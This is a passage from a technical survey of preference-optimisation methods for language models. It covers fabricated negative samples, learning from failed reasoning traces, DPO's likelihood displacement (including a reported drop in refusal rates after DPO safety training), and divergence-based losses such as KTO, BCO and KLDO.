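If near-misses are the most useful negatives, developers could produce them deliberately. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes training a separate model to write convincing wrong solutions, using GRPO with the usual reward reversed. A well-formatted solution with a wrong answer earned 1 point, plus bonuses from a reward model and a language-model judge for reasoning that looked sound. A well-formatted solution with a right answer earned only the judge's bonus, and badly formatted text earned −1. Without that penalty, the model could be wrong just by omitting its final answer.

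The fabricated solutions were plausible by the reward model's standards. In one example, it scored a fabricated solution at 3.34, a correct one at 3.21, and an ordinary failed one at −3.13. A language model classified the errors in ordinary failures mostly as faulty logic, and those in fabricated solutions mostly as false facts or misapplied theorems within otherwise coherent arguments.

Di and colleagues tested these negatives on three models already trained with reinforcement learning. They gave each model a round of DPO, using its own correct solutions as the preferred answers and negatives from one of three sources. The table gives the mean score over seven tests, five in mathematics and two in science.

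| Training after reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| DPO, ordinary failures | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO, failures from a generator trained with a judge | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| DPO, plausible failures | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Only the plausible failures raised the average scores of all three models, and the gains were just 0.3 to 0.6 points. The averages printed in the paper are too low because they equal the sum of the seven scores divided by eight. The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03%, which none of the three models reaches in points or in relative terms. The larger Qwen model rose from 11.0 to 14.7 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but the test has 30 problems, so the gain is about one more solved problem. The same model fell from 39.9 to 36.4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level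 science questions.

The evidence that ordinary failures can do harm is stronger, particularly for the smaller Qwen model, which lost more than four points. A further experiment confirms that a close imitation of a correct solution is a useful negative sample only if it contains a real mistake. When Di and colleagues removed the requirement to be wrong from the generator's reward and applied DPO to the original 7-billion-parameter model, its mathematics average fell from 33.3 to 27.0. With the full reward, it rose to 34.5.

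### Imitating failed solutions

Some researchers do the opposite and train models to reproduce failed solutions. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 long reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its answer. For the same prompts, one run used only traces with correct final answers and another used only traces with wrong ones.

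| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for comparison | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Trained on correct traces | 52.8 | 39.4 |
| Trained on failed traces | 41.7 | 34.0 |

Training only on failures gave most of the benefit of training on successes. A stronger model wrote the traces, and even the failed ones show checking, backtracking and trying another method, which the student could learn without a right answer. The comparison model is the developer's chat version of Qwen rather than the base model where training started, so the difference from 10.0 does not measure the gain exactly.

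Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, found cases where imitating failures worked better than imitating successes. They trained five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on either correct or failed traces from Qwen3-8B. After training on mathematics, the two kinds of trace gave similar results on mathematics tests. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 53.5 with both. On general reasoning tests, however, it scored 66.2 with failed traces and 51.4 with correct ones, and the average advantage of failed traces across the five models was 12 points. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the failures, which made the training data harder to fit by shortcuts. Models trained on failures also had higher entropy while reasoning and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often.

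Many of these traces were probably marked wrong by mistake. Tian and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the errors, and it attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 failed mathematics traces to a wrong reference answer or a misread final answer. About 71% of the negative mathematics data may therefore have been sound. For traces on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the share was 23%. Training on failed MMLU traces still did better outside their own domain, but by only 2.0 points on mathematics and 1.4 on other tests. The failed traces may also have come from harder problems, which could improve a model whether or not the final answers were right. The experiment is good evidence against discarding every trace a checker rejects, but weaker evidence that mistakes themselves help a model generalise.

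Tian and colleagues also proposed GLOW, a method that uses all the traces without sorting them. It gives more weight to a trace if the model's loss on it has fallen little since the previous pass through the data. Early in training, these were more often failed traces. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics, using GLOW instead of equal weights raised its average score from 52.7 to 55.2 on mathematics and from 65.6 to 67.3 on general reasoning.

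### An error in one part, a label on the whole

A failed answer is labeled wrong as a whole, but the error may affect only part of it. This is why training a model to imitate failed answers and training it to make them less likely can both help. Imitation also makes the mistakes more likely, while lowering the probability of the whole answer also makes its sound steps less likely.

Yang and colleagues give an example in which a model adds up the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. It correctly finds 14 terms, from 105 to 196, but computes 105 + 196 as 299 instead of 301, which gives a total of 2,093. It then adds the terms one by one and gets the right total, 2,107. After more back and forth, it answers 2,093. Penalizing this whole trace would discourage the check that found the right total, and imitating it would teach the model to disregard such a check.

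A model's existing ability affects which of the two drawbacks matters more. A base model that has not learned to reason at length can gain a lot from imitating flawed reasoning. Yang and colleagues started instead with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned from the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Fine-tuning it on its own correct answers lowered its average score on four mathematics and coding tests from 66.1 to 64.6. Reinforcement training that also penalised its failed answers raised the average to 67.4.

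Penalising whole answers can work because sound steps also appear in successful answers. Suppose eight of ten sampled solutions begin with a good step, and four of those eight succeed. The other two begin with a bad step and fail. With the average reward, 0.4, as the baseline, each success has a weight of 0.6 and each failure −0.4. The good first step gets a total weight of 4 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the bad one gets −0.8. The good step becomes more likely even though half the solutions containing it failed. This balancing needs several samples that share a step, which a single DPO pair cannot provide, and long solutions rarely repeat each other closely.

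For long solutions, Yang and colleagues therefore judged individual steps. They split each failed answer into steps, then used a language model and a process reward model, which scores individual steps, to mark each one right or wrong. A step that built on an earlier error counted as wrong, but one that corrected the error or started a new approach could count as right. If both models marked a step right, the researchers halved its penalty in training. This raised the average over the four tests from 67.4 to 68.5. Giving these steps a small reward also led to better results on AIME problems than penalizing them fully.

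The judges often disagreed. The language model approved 55% of the text in failed answers and the process reward model approved 32%, but only 22% was approved by both. Yet using either judge alone gave nearly the same results on AIME as requiring both to agree, so the method seems to tolerate many labelling errors.

Later work tries to credit steps with less reliance on a judge's opinion. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) breaks a hard problem into smaller ones with checkable answers and rewards only the unbroken run of correct answers from the start. If a model solves the first, second and fourth of four parts, it gets credit for two, because rewarding the fourth could encourage it to skip the hard third part. *TrajEvolve* (2026) trains agents that carry out tasks, such as cleaning an object in a simulated house. It replays a successful run with one step removed at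 a time to see which steps were needed. In one run, the first four steps, all fruitless searches of drawers, were unnecessary. Removing steps cannot find the mistake in a run that failed, so the results are used to train a model that looks for the first wrong step in failed runs.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also trains a model to find wrong steps. For failed runs, the main part of the reward multiplies two scores, one for leaving correct steps unmarked and one for catching mistakes. This product is zero if the model marks every step as wrong, as a penalty on the whole answer in effect does.

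## Pairwise losses and the falling probability of preferred answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known pairwise loss, trains a model on preferences without running reinforcement learning. It often lowers the probability of the preferred answers, a side effect that its derivation does not suggest.

### From comparisons to a loss

In the older procedure, developers fit a reward model and then maximise the regularised reward by reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged the two stages. They started from the formula for the best regularised policy π\*, solved for the reward:

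r(y) = β log( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only a difference of rewards: a judge prefers answer w to answer l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)). Both rewards contain the same β log Z, so it cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π\* and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice gives the DPO loss:

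L = −log σ( β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) )

The quantity β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the implicit reward of y, written r̂(y). Minimising L fits a Bradley-Terry model with r̂ as its reward. This loses no generality, because any reward function can be written in this form up to a constant for each prompt, which changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. On sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the reinforcement learning methods Rafailov and colleagues compared it with.

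The gradient of the loss has three parts:

∇L = −β · σ( r̂(l) − r̂(w) ) · [ ∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l) ]

Training moves against this gradient, so the first term in the bracket raises the probability of the preferred answer and the second lowers that of the rejected one. The weight in front of the bracket is close to 1 when the rejected answer has a much higher implicit reward than the preferred one, 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, and close to 0 when the preferred answer's reward is much higher. Without this weight, the model could degenerate.

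In the four-answer example with A preferred to C and β = 1, the policy starts equal to the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero, the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69 and the weight is 0.5. The two terms in the bracket cancel for the logits of B and D, so a step of size 1 adds 0.5 to A's logit, subtracts 0.5 from C's and leaves the other two unchanged. A's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.35, C's falls from 0.50 to 0.33, and the total probability of correct answers rises from 0.30 to 0.46.

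### One loss, three policies

The loss depends only on the margin, the difference between the two implicit rewards. In the table, three quite different policies have the same margin because each increases the ratio of A's probability to C's fivefold.

| | Start | A gains | B gains | D gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, preferred) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B (correct) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
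| C (wrong, rejected) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| D (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Total correct | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

In the last two columns, the preferred answer's probability has halved, yet the loss is as low as in the column where that probability doubled. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect, in which training reduces the loss while the average log-likelihood of the preferred answers falls, likelihood displacement. The paper calls it benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one (here, B) and catastrophic when they are much worse (here, D).

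Displacement, a fall in the preferred answer's probability, can occur even when the loss is low, but the low loss doesn't cause it. If training could change each answer's logit independently, a DPO step would never lower the preferred answer's probability, because no other logit would rise as much. Displacement must therefore come from the parameters that answers share.

### Where the probability goes

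Razin and colleagues looked for the simplest case in which displacement occurs. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model replied with one token to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every setting. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

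| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Unwanted tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none reported |

In the first three rows, training the model to prefer one of two similar words made the opposite answer more likely. In the last row, other spellings of "yes" became more likely, which is harmless.

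This happens because of how a model computes logits. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding. Each token also has a list of numbers, called its unembedding, and its logit is the inner product of the two lists (the sum of the products of matching entries). A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, which raises the logit of every token whose unembedding has a positive inner product with that difference.

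In an invented example, each token's unembedding has two entries, the first of which represents agreement: Yes = (1, 1), No = (−1, 1) and Never = (−2, 0). No is the preferred answer and Never the rejected one, and their difference, No minus Never, is (1, 1). Moving the hidden embedding by half of that difference adds 1 to the logit of Yes, leaves No unchanged and subtracts 1 from Never. If the probabilities of No, Yes and Never were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, they become 0.75, 0.24 and 0.02. No has gained on Never, as the loss requires, but Yes has gained on both because the subtraction removed most of what No and Never have in common, their negative meaning. A real training step also changes the unembeddings, which pushes the preferred token up, so whether its probability falls depends on which effect is larger.

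For longer answers, the hidden embeddings along the two texts matter too. Razin and colleagues used them to define a similarity score called CHES, which sums the hidden embeddings over each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the preferred sum's inner product with itself. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher the score, the more the probability of the preferred answers fell, and in the groups with low scores it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, although earlier work had attributed displacement to it. The similarity that matters is between the model's hidden embeddings, and it partly reflects length, since pairs with high scores often had a rejected answer longer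 than the preferred one.

The most worrying result is that DPO can make models refuse fewer unsafe requests even when the training is meant only to make them refuse. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two replies to each request, and ran DPO with refusals preferred to compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on held-out prompts. As with No and Never, lowering the probability of one refusal also lowers the probability of others. Training only on pairs in which both replies complied also lowered refusal rates.

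Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the damage and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to about 15% of the pairs still helped. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled replies from many different models caused no displacement, which suggests that the choice of pairs caused the problem.

### A condition on the two gradients

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give a general condition that does not depend on how the network is built. Write s_w and s_l for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, and a and b for the weights that a loss puts on raising w and lowering l. For small steps:

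- rate of change of log π(w) = a‖s_w‖² − b⟨s_w, s_l⟩
- rate of change of log π(l) = a⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − b‖s_l‖²

Here ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients and ‖s‖ is the length of a gradient s. In DPO the two weights are always equal, so the preferred answer's probability falls exactly when ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ is greater than ‖s_w‖². For this to happen, the rejected answer's gradient must be longer than the preferred answer's, however similar their directions are. With free logits, the inner product for A and C is −0.36 and ‖s_w‖² is 0.94, so A's probability rises.

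Suppose instead that the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, so their inner product is 1.2. With equal weights (a = b), log π(w) changes at a rate of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and log π(l) at 1.2 − 4 = −2.8, so both fall. If a/b is between 1.2 and 3.3, log π(w) rises and log π(l) falls. Above 3.3, both rise. Putting more weight on the preferred answer can therefore make the rejected answer more likely too, as happened in the paper's runs with CPO, a pairwise loss with an added likelihood term.

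The paper's remedy, reward calibration, rescales the weights during training so that a/b equals ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. For Mistral-7B trained with DPO, this raised the average over six tests from 24.3 to 36.4. The gain is hard to interpret because the uncalibrated model scored 22.7 on ARC, about what guessing would give, but a normal 37.6 on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, which a model that had broken down would be unlikely to achieve. Runs that were already sound changed little. The average rose from 44.8 to 45.3 for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, and by 0.01 for SimPO, another pairwise loss, on Mistral-7B.

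### A few tokens carry much of the fall

The fall in an answer's log-likelihood can be spread unevenly over its tokens. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) compared the log-likelihood of each token before and after DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most changes lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the largest fall within each answer was typically about −10, which by itself divides the probability of that token, and so of the whole answer, by about 22,000. For example, if 199 tokens of a 200-token answer gain 0.02 each and the other loses 10, the answer's log-likelihood falls by about 6, even though almost every token has become more likely.

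This helps explain why models trained with DPO often write better answers even as the preferred answers in their training data become less likely. Im and colleagues attribute the outliers to the gradient of a log-likelihood, which is inversely proportional to the token's probability, so unlikely tokens dominate the update. A model seldom samples such tokens anyway, so lowering their probability further has little effect on what it writes, unless the meaning depends on one of them, as in the one-word experiments.

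### Holding up the preferred answer

The most direct repair adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss, −log π(w), with some weight. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron used such a term, according to Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. DPO-Positive, proposed by Pal and colleagues in 2024, acts only when needed. It subtracts from the margin a penalty proportional to

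max( 0, log( π_ref(w) / π(w) ) )

which is zero unless the preferred answer has become less likely than it was under the reference policy. With a penalty weight of 5, the column "A gains" in the earlier table keeps its loss of 0.18, while the other two go up to 2.0, well above the starting loss. The penalty thus rules out the policy that moved its probability to the correct answer B along with the one that moved it to D.

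The Bielik team chose DPO-Positive for this reason when training its Polish language model. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that ordinary DPO can lower the probability of preferred answers, especially when the two answers barely differ. The team also used a reward model to select suitably distinct pairs, which is in line with the CHES results.

Im and colleagues measured the trade-offs of these repairs. They trained three models on UltraFeedback and recorded how often a judge preferred their answers to GPT-4's, adjusted for length, and how much their scores changed on average across seven tests of knowledge and common sense. The table also includes their own method, N-DPO, which penalises any change in the combined probability of the preferred and rejected answers, averaged over their length.

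| Training | Mistral-7B: win rate | Mistral-7B: tests | Llama-3.1-8B: win rate | Llama-3.1-8B: tests | OLMo-7B: win rate | OLMo-7B: tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | – | 18.8 | – | 4.5 | – |
| DPO | 23.7 | −2.8 | 21.7 | −3.3 | 9.0 | −1.6 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 20.1 | +3.9 | 4.1 | +0.5 | 2.7 | −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 | +0.8 | 15.9 | +1.4 | 4.4 | +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 | −1.0 | 25.0 | +3.0 | 9.9 | +0.7 |

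DPO-Positive protected general ability on all three models but lost the entire gain in answer quality. The plain likelihood term gave erratic results. Its win rate of 4.1 on Llama looks more like a badly tuned run than a fair measure of the method, since Llama 3.1's own developers used a similar term. N-DPO had the highest win rate throughout, though its inventors ran the comparison. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, a likelihood term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusals more.

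This kind of repair seems to reduce the separation between good and bad answers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found in theory and experiment that raising the probability of preferred answers reduces the reward margin. Another option is to penalize the rejected answer less. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, work with models that describe images, where both answers often name the same objects correctly, so penalizing the rejected description also lowers the probability of the shared words in the preferred one. Their loss multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor that stays at 1 until the margin reaches a target set by the answers' length, then shrinks towards 0. With this loss, the preferred answers' rewards stopped falling.

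### Changing the penalty towards the reference

DPO inherits its use of the logarithm from the KL penalty, and other penalties lead to other losses. An f-divergence has the form

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) · f(t(y)), with t(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) and f(1) = 0

Choosing f(t) = t log t gives KL(π ‖ π_ref). Giving an answer slightly more probability gains its reward r(y) and costs βf′(t(y)), where f′ is the slope of f. At the best policy no transfer between answers can help, so the difference between gain and cost is the same for every answer. The reward difference between w and l must then equal βf′(t(w)) − βf′(t(l)), and substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives the f-DPO loss:

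L = −log σ( βf′(t(w)) − βf′(t(l)) )

With the KL penalty, f′(t) is log t + 1, the ones cancel, and the loss reduces to DPO. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) introduced this family of losses to control the diversity of answers. The KL penalty generally gave the best alignment but the least varied answers, while other choices of f gave more varied answers but weaker alignment.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) used the same family to study displacement. They proved that the f-DPO loss also follows from a second objective, which applies the penalty only to answers in the dataset. Since a prompt usually comes with just two answers, this leaves nearly everything the model could write unpenalized. They also found that if f has its minimum at c, with c no greater than 1, and some answer outside the dataset has at least as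 high a reward as those in it, the best policies for this second objective give every answer in the dataset, preferred or rejected, at most c times its reference probability.

For KL, c is 1/e, or 0.37. In the example, let A and C be the recorded pair, with rewards of 1 and 0 as before and β = 1. The ordinary KL penalty gave A a probability of 0.36 and C 0.33. With the penalty restricted to the pair, A and C each drop to 0.07, and the remaining 0.86 goes to B. In both cases, the ratio of A's probability to C's is 2.7 times its starting value, so the DPO loss is identical. B happens to be correct, but nothing in the recorded pair shows that it has the high reward.

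To avoid this forced fall in the preferred answer's probability, f must have its minimum at 1 or above. Pipano and colleagues chose f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at exactly 1, and called the resulting loss SquaredPO. With this loss, A stays at 0.20 in the restricted problem while C falls to 0.28. The condition is necessary but has not been proved sufficient. It also applies only to optimal policies, not to the course of training, during which DPO sometimes raises the probability of preferred answers, as Razin and colleagues found for dissimilar pairs.

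The SquaredPO loss looks like DPO with β divided by t(y), separately for each answer. Pipano and colleagues reason that β grows as the preferred answer becomes less likely, which pulls its probability back up. The gradient suggests another reason, which is that SquaredPO stops much sooner than DPO. At β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, the SquaredPO update practically vanishes once the rejected answer is 400 times less likely than at the start, if the preferred answer has held steady, while the DPO update still has 97% of its initial weight. However, once the rejected answer has fallen further than the preferred one, SquaredPO also puts relatively more weight on the rejected answer than DPO does, which by the condition on gradients should make displacement worse.

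The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, with four passes through the data. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with those of the original model.

| Passes | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

χPO is an earlier loss whose f has its minimum at 0.57, and it comes out between the other two, as the theory would have it. Preferred answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less. Of those that fell in the first pass, 99.6% went on falling in every later pass with DPO and 4.2% with SquaredPO. With a small Qwen model and UltraFeedback the shares were 35.6% and 1.6%. SquaredPO prevented deterioration here rather than producing improvement, since its summaries were never much better than the untrained model's. After a single pass, the usual length of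 DPO training, the three methods were about equal on two general chat tests.

### Is displacement always harmful?

Some fall is expected because of how DPO is normally set up. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers first. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that if this step has already made those answers as likely as possible on average, any later change must make them less likely. They found that without this step, the implicit rewards of preferred answers stayed above zero. But the fine-tuning cannot be the full explanation, because Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in models that had skipped it. It also doesn't explain a fall from 0.85 to 0.01.

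Shi and colleagues go further and argue that a moderate fall in the likelihood of preferred answers is useful. They trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with three pairwise losses at several strengths, and scored the results with a reward model. Answer quality did not keep rising with the likelihood of the preferred answers, and a curve with a peak fitted the data about 25% better than a straight line. Models with higher likelihoods recalled facts better, while those with slightly lower likelihoods gave more varied output and did better on new prompts. These are correlations across runs that also differed in loss and strength, so they don't isolate the effect of likelihood. The N-DPO results count against the stronger claim that a fall is necessary, because on Llama that method kept the likelihood of preferred answers steady and still improved the win rate.

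Shi and colleagues propose monitoring the ten most likely tokens at each position to detect when the probability of preferred answers has fallen too far. The warning signs are that the entropy among these tokens starts to decrease or their combined probability shrinks. Neither sign depends on what the tokens mean. In the invented case of No and Never, entropy rises from 0.52 to 0.63 as Yes becomes more likely, so the change would appear healthy. For safety training, developers would have to sample answers and check their meaning.

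## Objectives that measure the divergence between preferred and rejected answers

DPO compares two answers to the same prompt. A related family of losses needs only a collection of preferred answers and a collection of rejected ones, which don't have to be paired. Training with one of these losses uses the policy's implicit reward to estimate how far apart the two collections are.

### Estimating a divergence from samples

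Write p₊ for the distribution of preferred answers, p₋ for that of rejected answers, and R(y) for the ratio p₊(y)/p₋(y). The f-divergence that *Beyond Reverse KL* uses to keep a policy near its reference can also measure the distance between these two distributions:

D_f(p₊ ‖ p₋) = Σ p₋(y) · f(R(y))

where f is again zero at 1, and convex.

The formula requires the probability of every answer under p₊ and p₋, but developers only have samples. The variational form gets around this. Define the conjugate of f as

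f\*(u) = max over t of ( ut − f(t) )

It follows that f(t) ≥ ut − f\*(u) for every u. The right-hand side is a straight line in t that never goes above the curve f. Now set t = R(y), let a scoring function T(y) pick the value of u for each answer, and average over p₋. Since p₋R = p₊, this gives

D_f(p₊ ‖ p₋) ≥ E₊[ T(y) ] − E₋[ f\*(T(y)) ]

where E₊ and E₋ are averages over preferred and rejected answers. Both can be estimated from samples. The two sides are equal when T(y) = f′(R(y)), so training T to make the right-hand side as large as possible estimates the divergence and recovers R along the way. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan analysed this estimator in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, well before anyone applied it to language models.

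In the four-answer example, suppose a judge ranks the answers A, B, C and D from best to worst. The starting policy writes two answers, and the judge puts the better one in the preferred collection and the worse one in the rejected collection. If the policy writes the same answer twice, one copy goes in each collection.

| Answer | Start | Preferred (p₊) | Rejected (p₋) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
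| A (correct) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 9 |
| B (correct) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 |
| C (wrong but plausible) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| D (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

For KL, f(t) = t log t and f\*(u) = e^(u−1). A crude scoring function that assigns 2 to A and B and 0.5 to C and D gives a lower bound of 0.47 on the divergence. The best scoring function, log R + 1, gives the true value, 0.78.

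R depends on an answer's quality and on the answers it is compared with. C is wrong, but its ratio is close to 1 because the policy's second answer is often D or another copy of C.

### The implicit reward as the scoring function

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, proposed that common alignment losses already work this way. The scoring function is the implicit reward r̂, as in DPO, so training the score also trains the policy. One adjustment is necessary. The implicit reward can be any real number, while f\* may be finite only on part of the line (for reverse KL, only below zero). An increasing function g, called the link, maps the reward into the permitted range. With T = g(r̂) and the sign reversed, the variational form becomes a loss to minimise:

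L = −E₊[ g(r̂(y)) ] + E₋[ f\*( g(r̂(y)) ) ]

The lowest possible value of L is −D_f(p₊ ‖ p₋). Three published losses have this form, apart from constants and small adjustments.

KTO corresponds to total variation, which is half the sum of |p₊ − p₋|. Ethayarajh and colleagues derived it in *KTO* (2024) from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses, so that developers could train on answers marked only as desirable or undesirable. To use a preference dataset, they treat each preferred answer as desirable and each rejected one as undesirable. With equal weights on the two kinds, the loss is 1 − E₊[σ(r̂)] + E₋[σ(r̂)]. In the example, total variation is 0.42, so this loss cannot go below 0.58. The full version also subtracts a reference point from every reward. The reference point estimates how far the policy has moved from π_ref, and according to *KTO*, it quickly approaches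 zero if developers have already fine-tuned π_ref on the same desirable answers.

Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences of p₊ and p₋ from their midpoint. Its loss is −E₊[log σ(r̂)] − E₋[log σ(−r̂)], again apart from a shift in the reward. This is ordinary logistic regression, with the policy as a classifier that separates preferred from rejected answers.

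KLDO, which Haldar and colleagues introduced, corresponds to KL. Papernotes, a site that summarises research papers, gives its loss as

L = −E₊[ r̂(y) ] + log E₋[ exp r̂(y) ]

This comes from the Donsker-Varadhan formula, a variational form specific to KL that takes the logarithm of the second average. The log of a small batch's average is a biased estimate, so KLDO keeps a moving average across batches.

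### How DPO relates

The general loss has a separate term for each answer. DPO doesn't fit this form because it puts both answers inside a single σ. In their conference slides, Haldar and colleagues list DPO as estimating a separate "DPO-induced divergence". According to Papernotes, they relate this divergence to total variation only through a bound, and find that it levels off when the preferred and rejected distributions are far apart.

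A closer fit comes from comparing pairs instead of single answers. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, show that DPO estimates the odds that a judge prefers w to l rather than l to w. That makes it the BCO loss applied to ordered pairs, with a classifier that tells a recorded pair from the same pair reversed. At the optimum,

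π(w)/π(l) = π_ref(w)/π_ref(l) × (odds that w beats l)^(1/β)

If a judge prefers A to C nine times out of ten, the odds are 9, and at β = 1 DPO multiplies the ratio of A to C by 9, from 0.4 to 3.6. The judge in the example never errs, so the odds are infinite and DPO's best policy always answers A, whatever β is. The divergence losses have a finite target for the same data because the policy sometimes writes A twice, which puts a copy of A in the rejected collection.

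Kim and colleagues also replace the logistic function with other convex functions and prove that the optimum stays the same. The choice of function changes only the weight on each pair, which matters because training seldom reaches the optimum.

These pairwise optima assume that the policy can reproduce all the odds at once, which isn't possible for every set of preferences. For example, if judges usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no single reward per answer can fit those preferences. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) proves that any method that fits the Bradley-Terry model cannot learn some preferences, however much data it has. A loss based on p₊ and p₋ avoids that assumption but discards the information about which answer beat which.

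### The best policy for each divergence

The best score is f′(R), and the score is g(r̂), so the best implicit reward is g⁻¹(f′(R)). Writing r̂ out as β log(π/π_ref) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( g⁻¹(f′(R(y))) / β )

For reverse KL, f(t) = −log t, so f′(R) = −1/R. The published link is g(r) = −e^(−r), and setting g(r) equal to f′(R) gives r = log R. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) lists f, g and the resulting reward for six divergences. The last four columns of the table below apply the formula to the example at β = 1.

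| Divergence | f(t) | Best reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t | log R + 1 | 0.711 | 0.119 | 0.162 | 0.009 |
| Reverse KL | −log t | log R | 0.711 | 0.119 | 0.162 | 0.009 |
| Jensen-Shannon | t log t − (t+1) log((t+1)/2) | log R | 0.711 | 0.119 | 0.162 | 0.009 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | ½ log R | 0.464 | 0.134 | 0.350 | 0.052 |
| Total variation | ½\|t − 1\| | +∞ if R > 1, −∞ if R < 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
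| Pearson χ² | (t − 1)² | 2(R − 1) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The extra 1 in the KL row multiplies every answer's probability by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are rescaled, so KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon have the same optimum. If the formula holds, any difference in their results can come only from finite data and optimisation.

Total variation takes no account of how far R is from 1. It removes C and D and leaves A twice as likely as B, which is also the target of positive-only training in this example. If C's ratio were slightly above 1 instead of 0.82, C would stay and become the most likely answer, with probability 0.625. Pearson's reward, by contrast, grows in proportion to R, so A gets a reward of 16 and B only 4, and taking the exponential makes A almost certain.

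The published link for total variation, ½σ(r), needs a small correction because it runs from 0 to ½, while the best score runs from −½ to ½. The loss therefore measures half the divergence, and the published formula for the best reward is undefined when R is below 1. For those values of R, the loss still pushes the reward towards −∞, as in the table.

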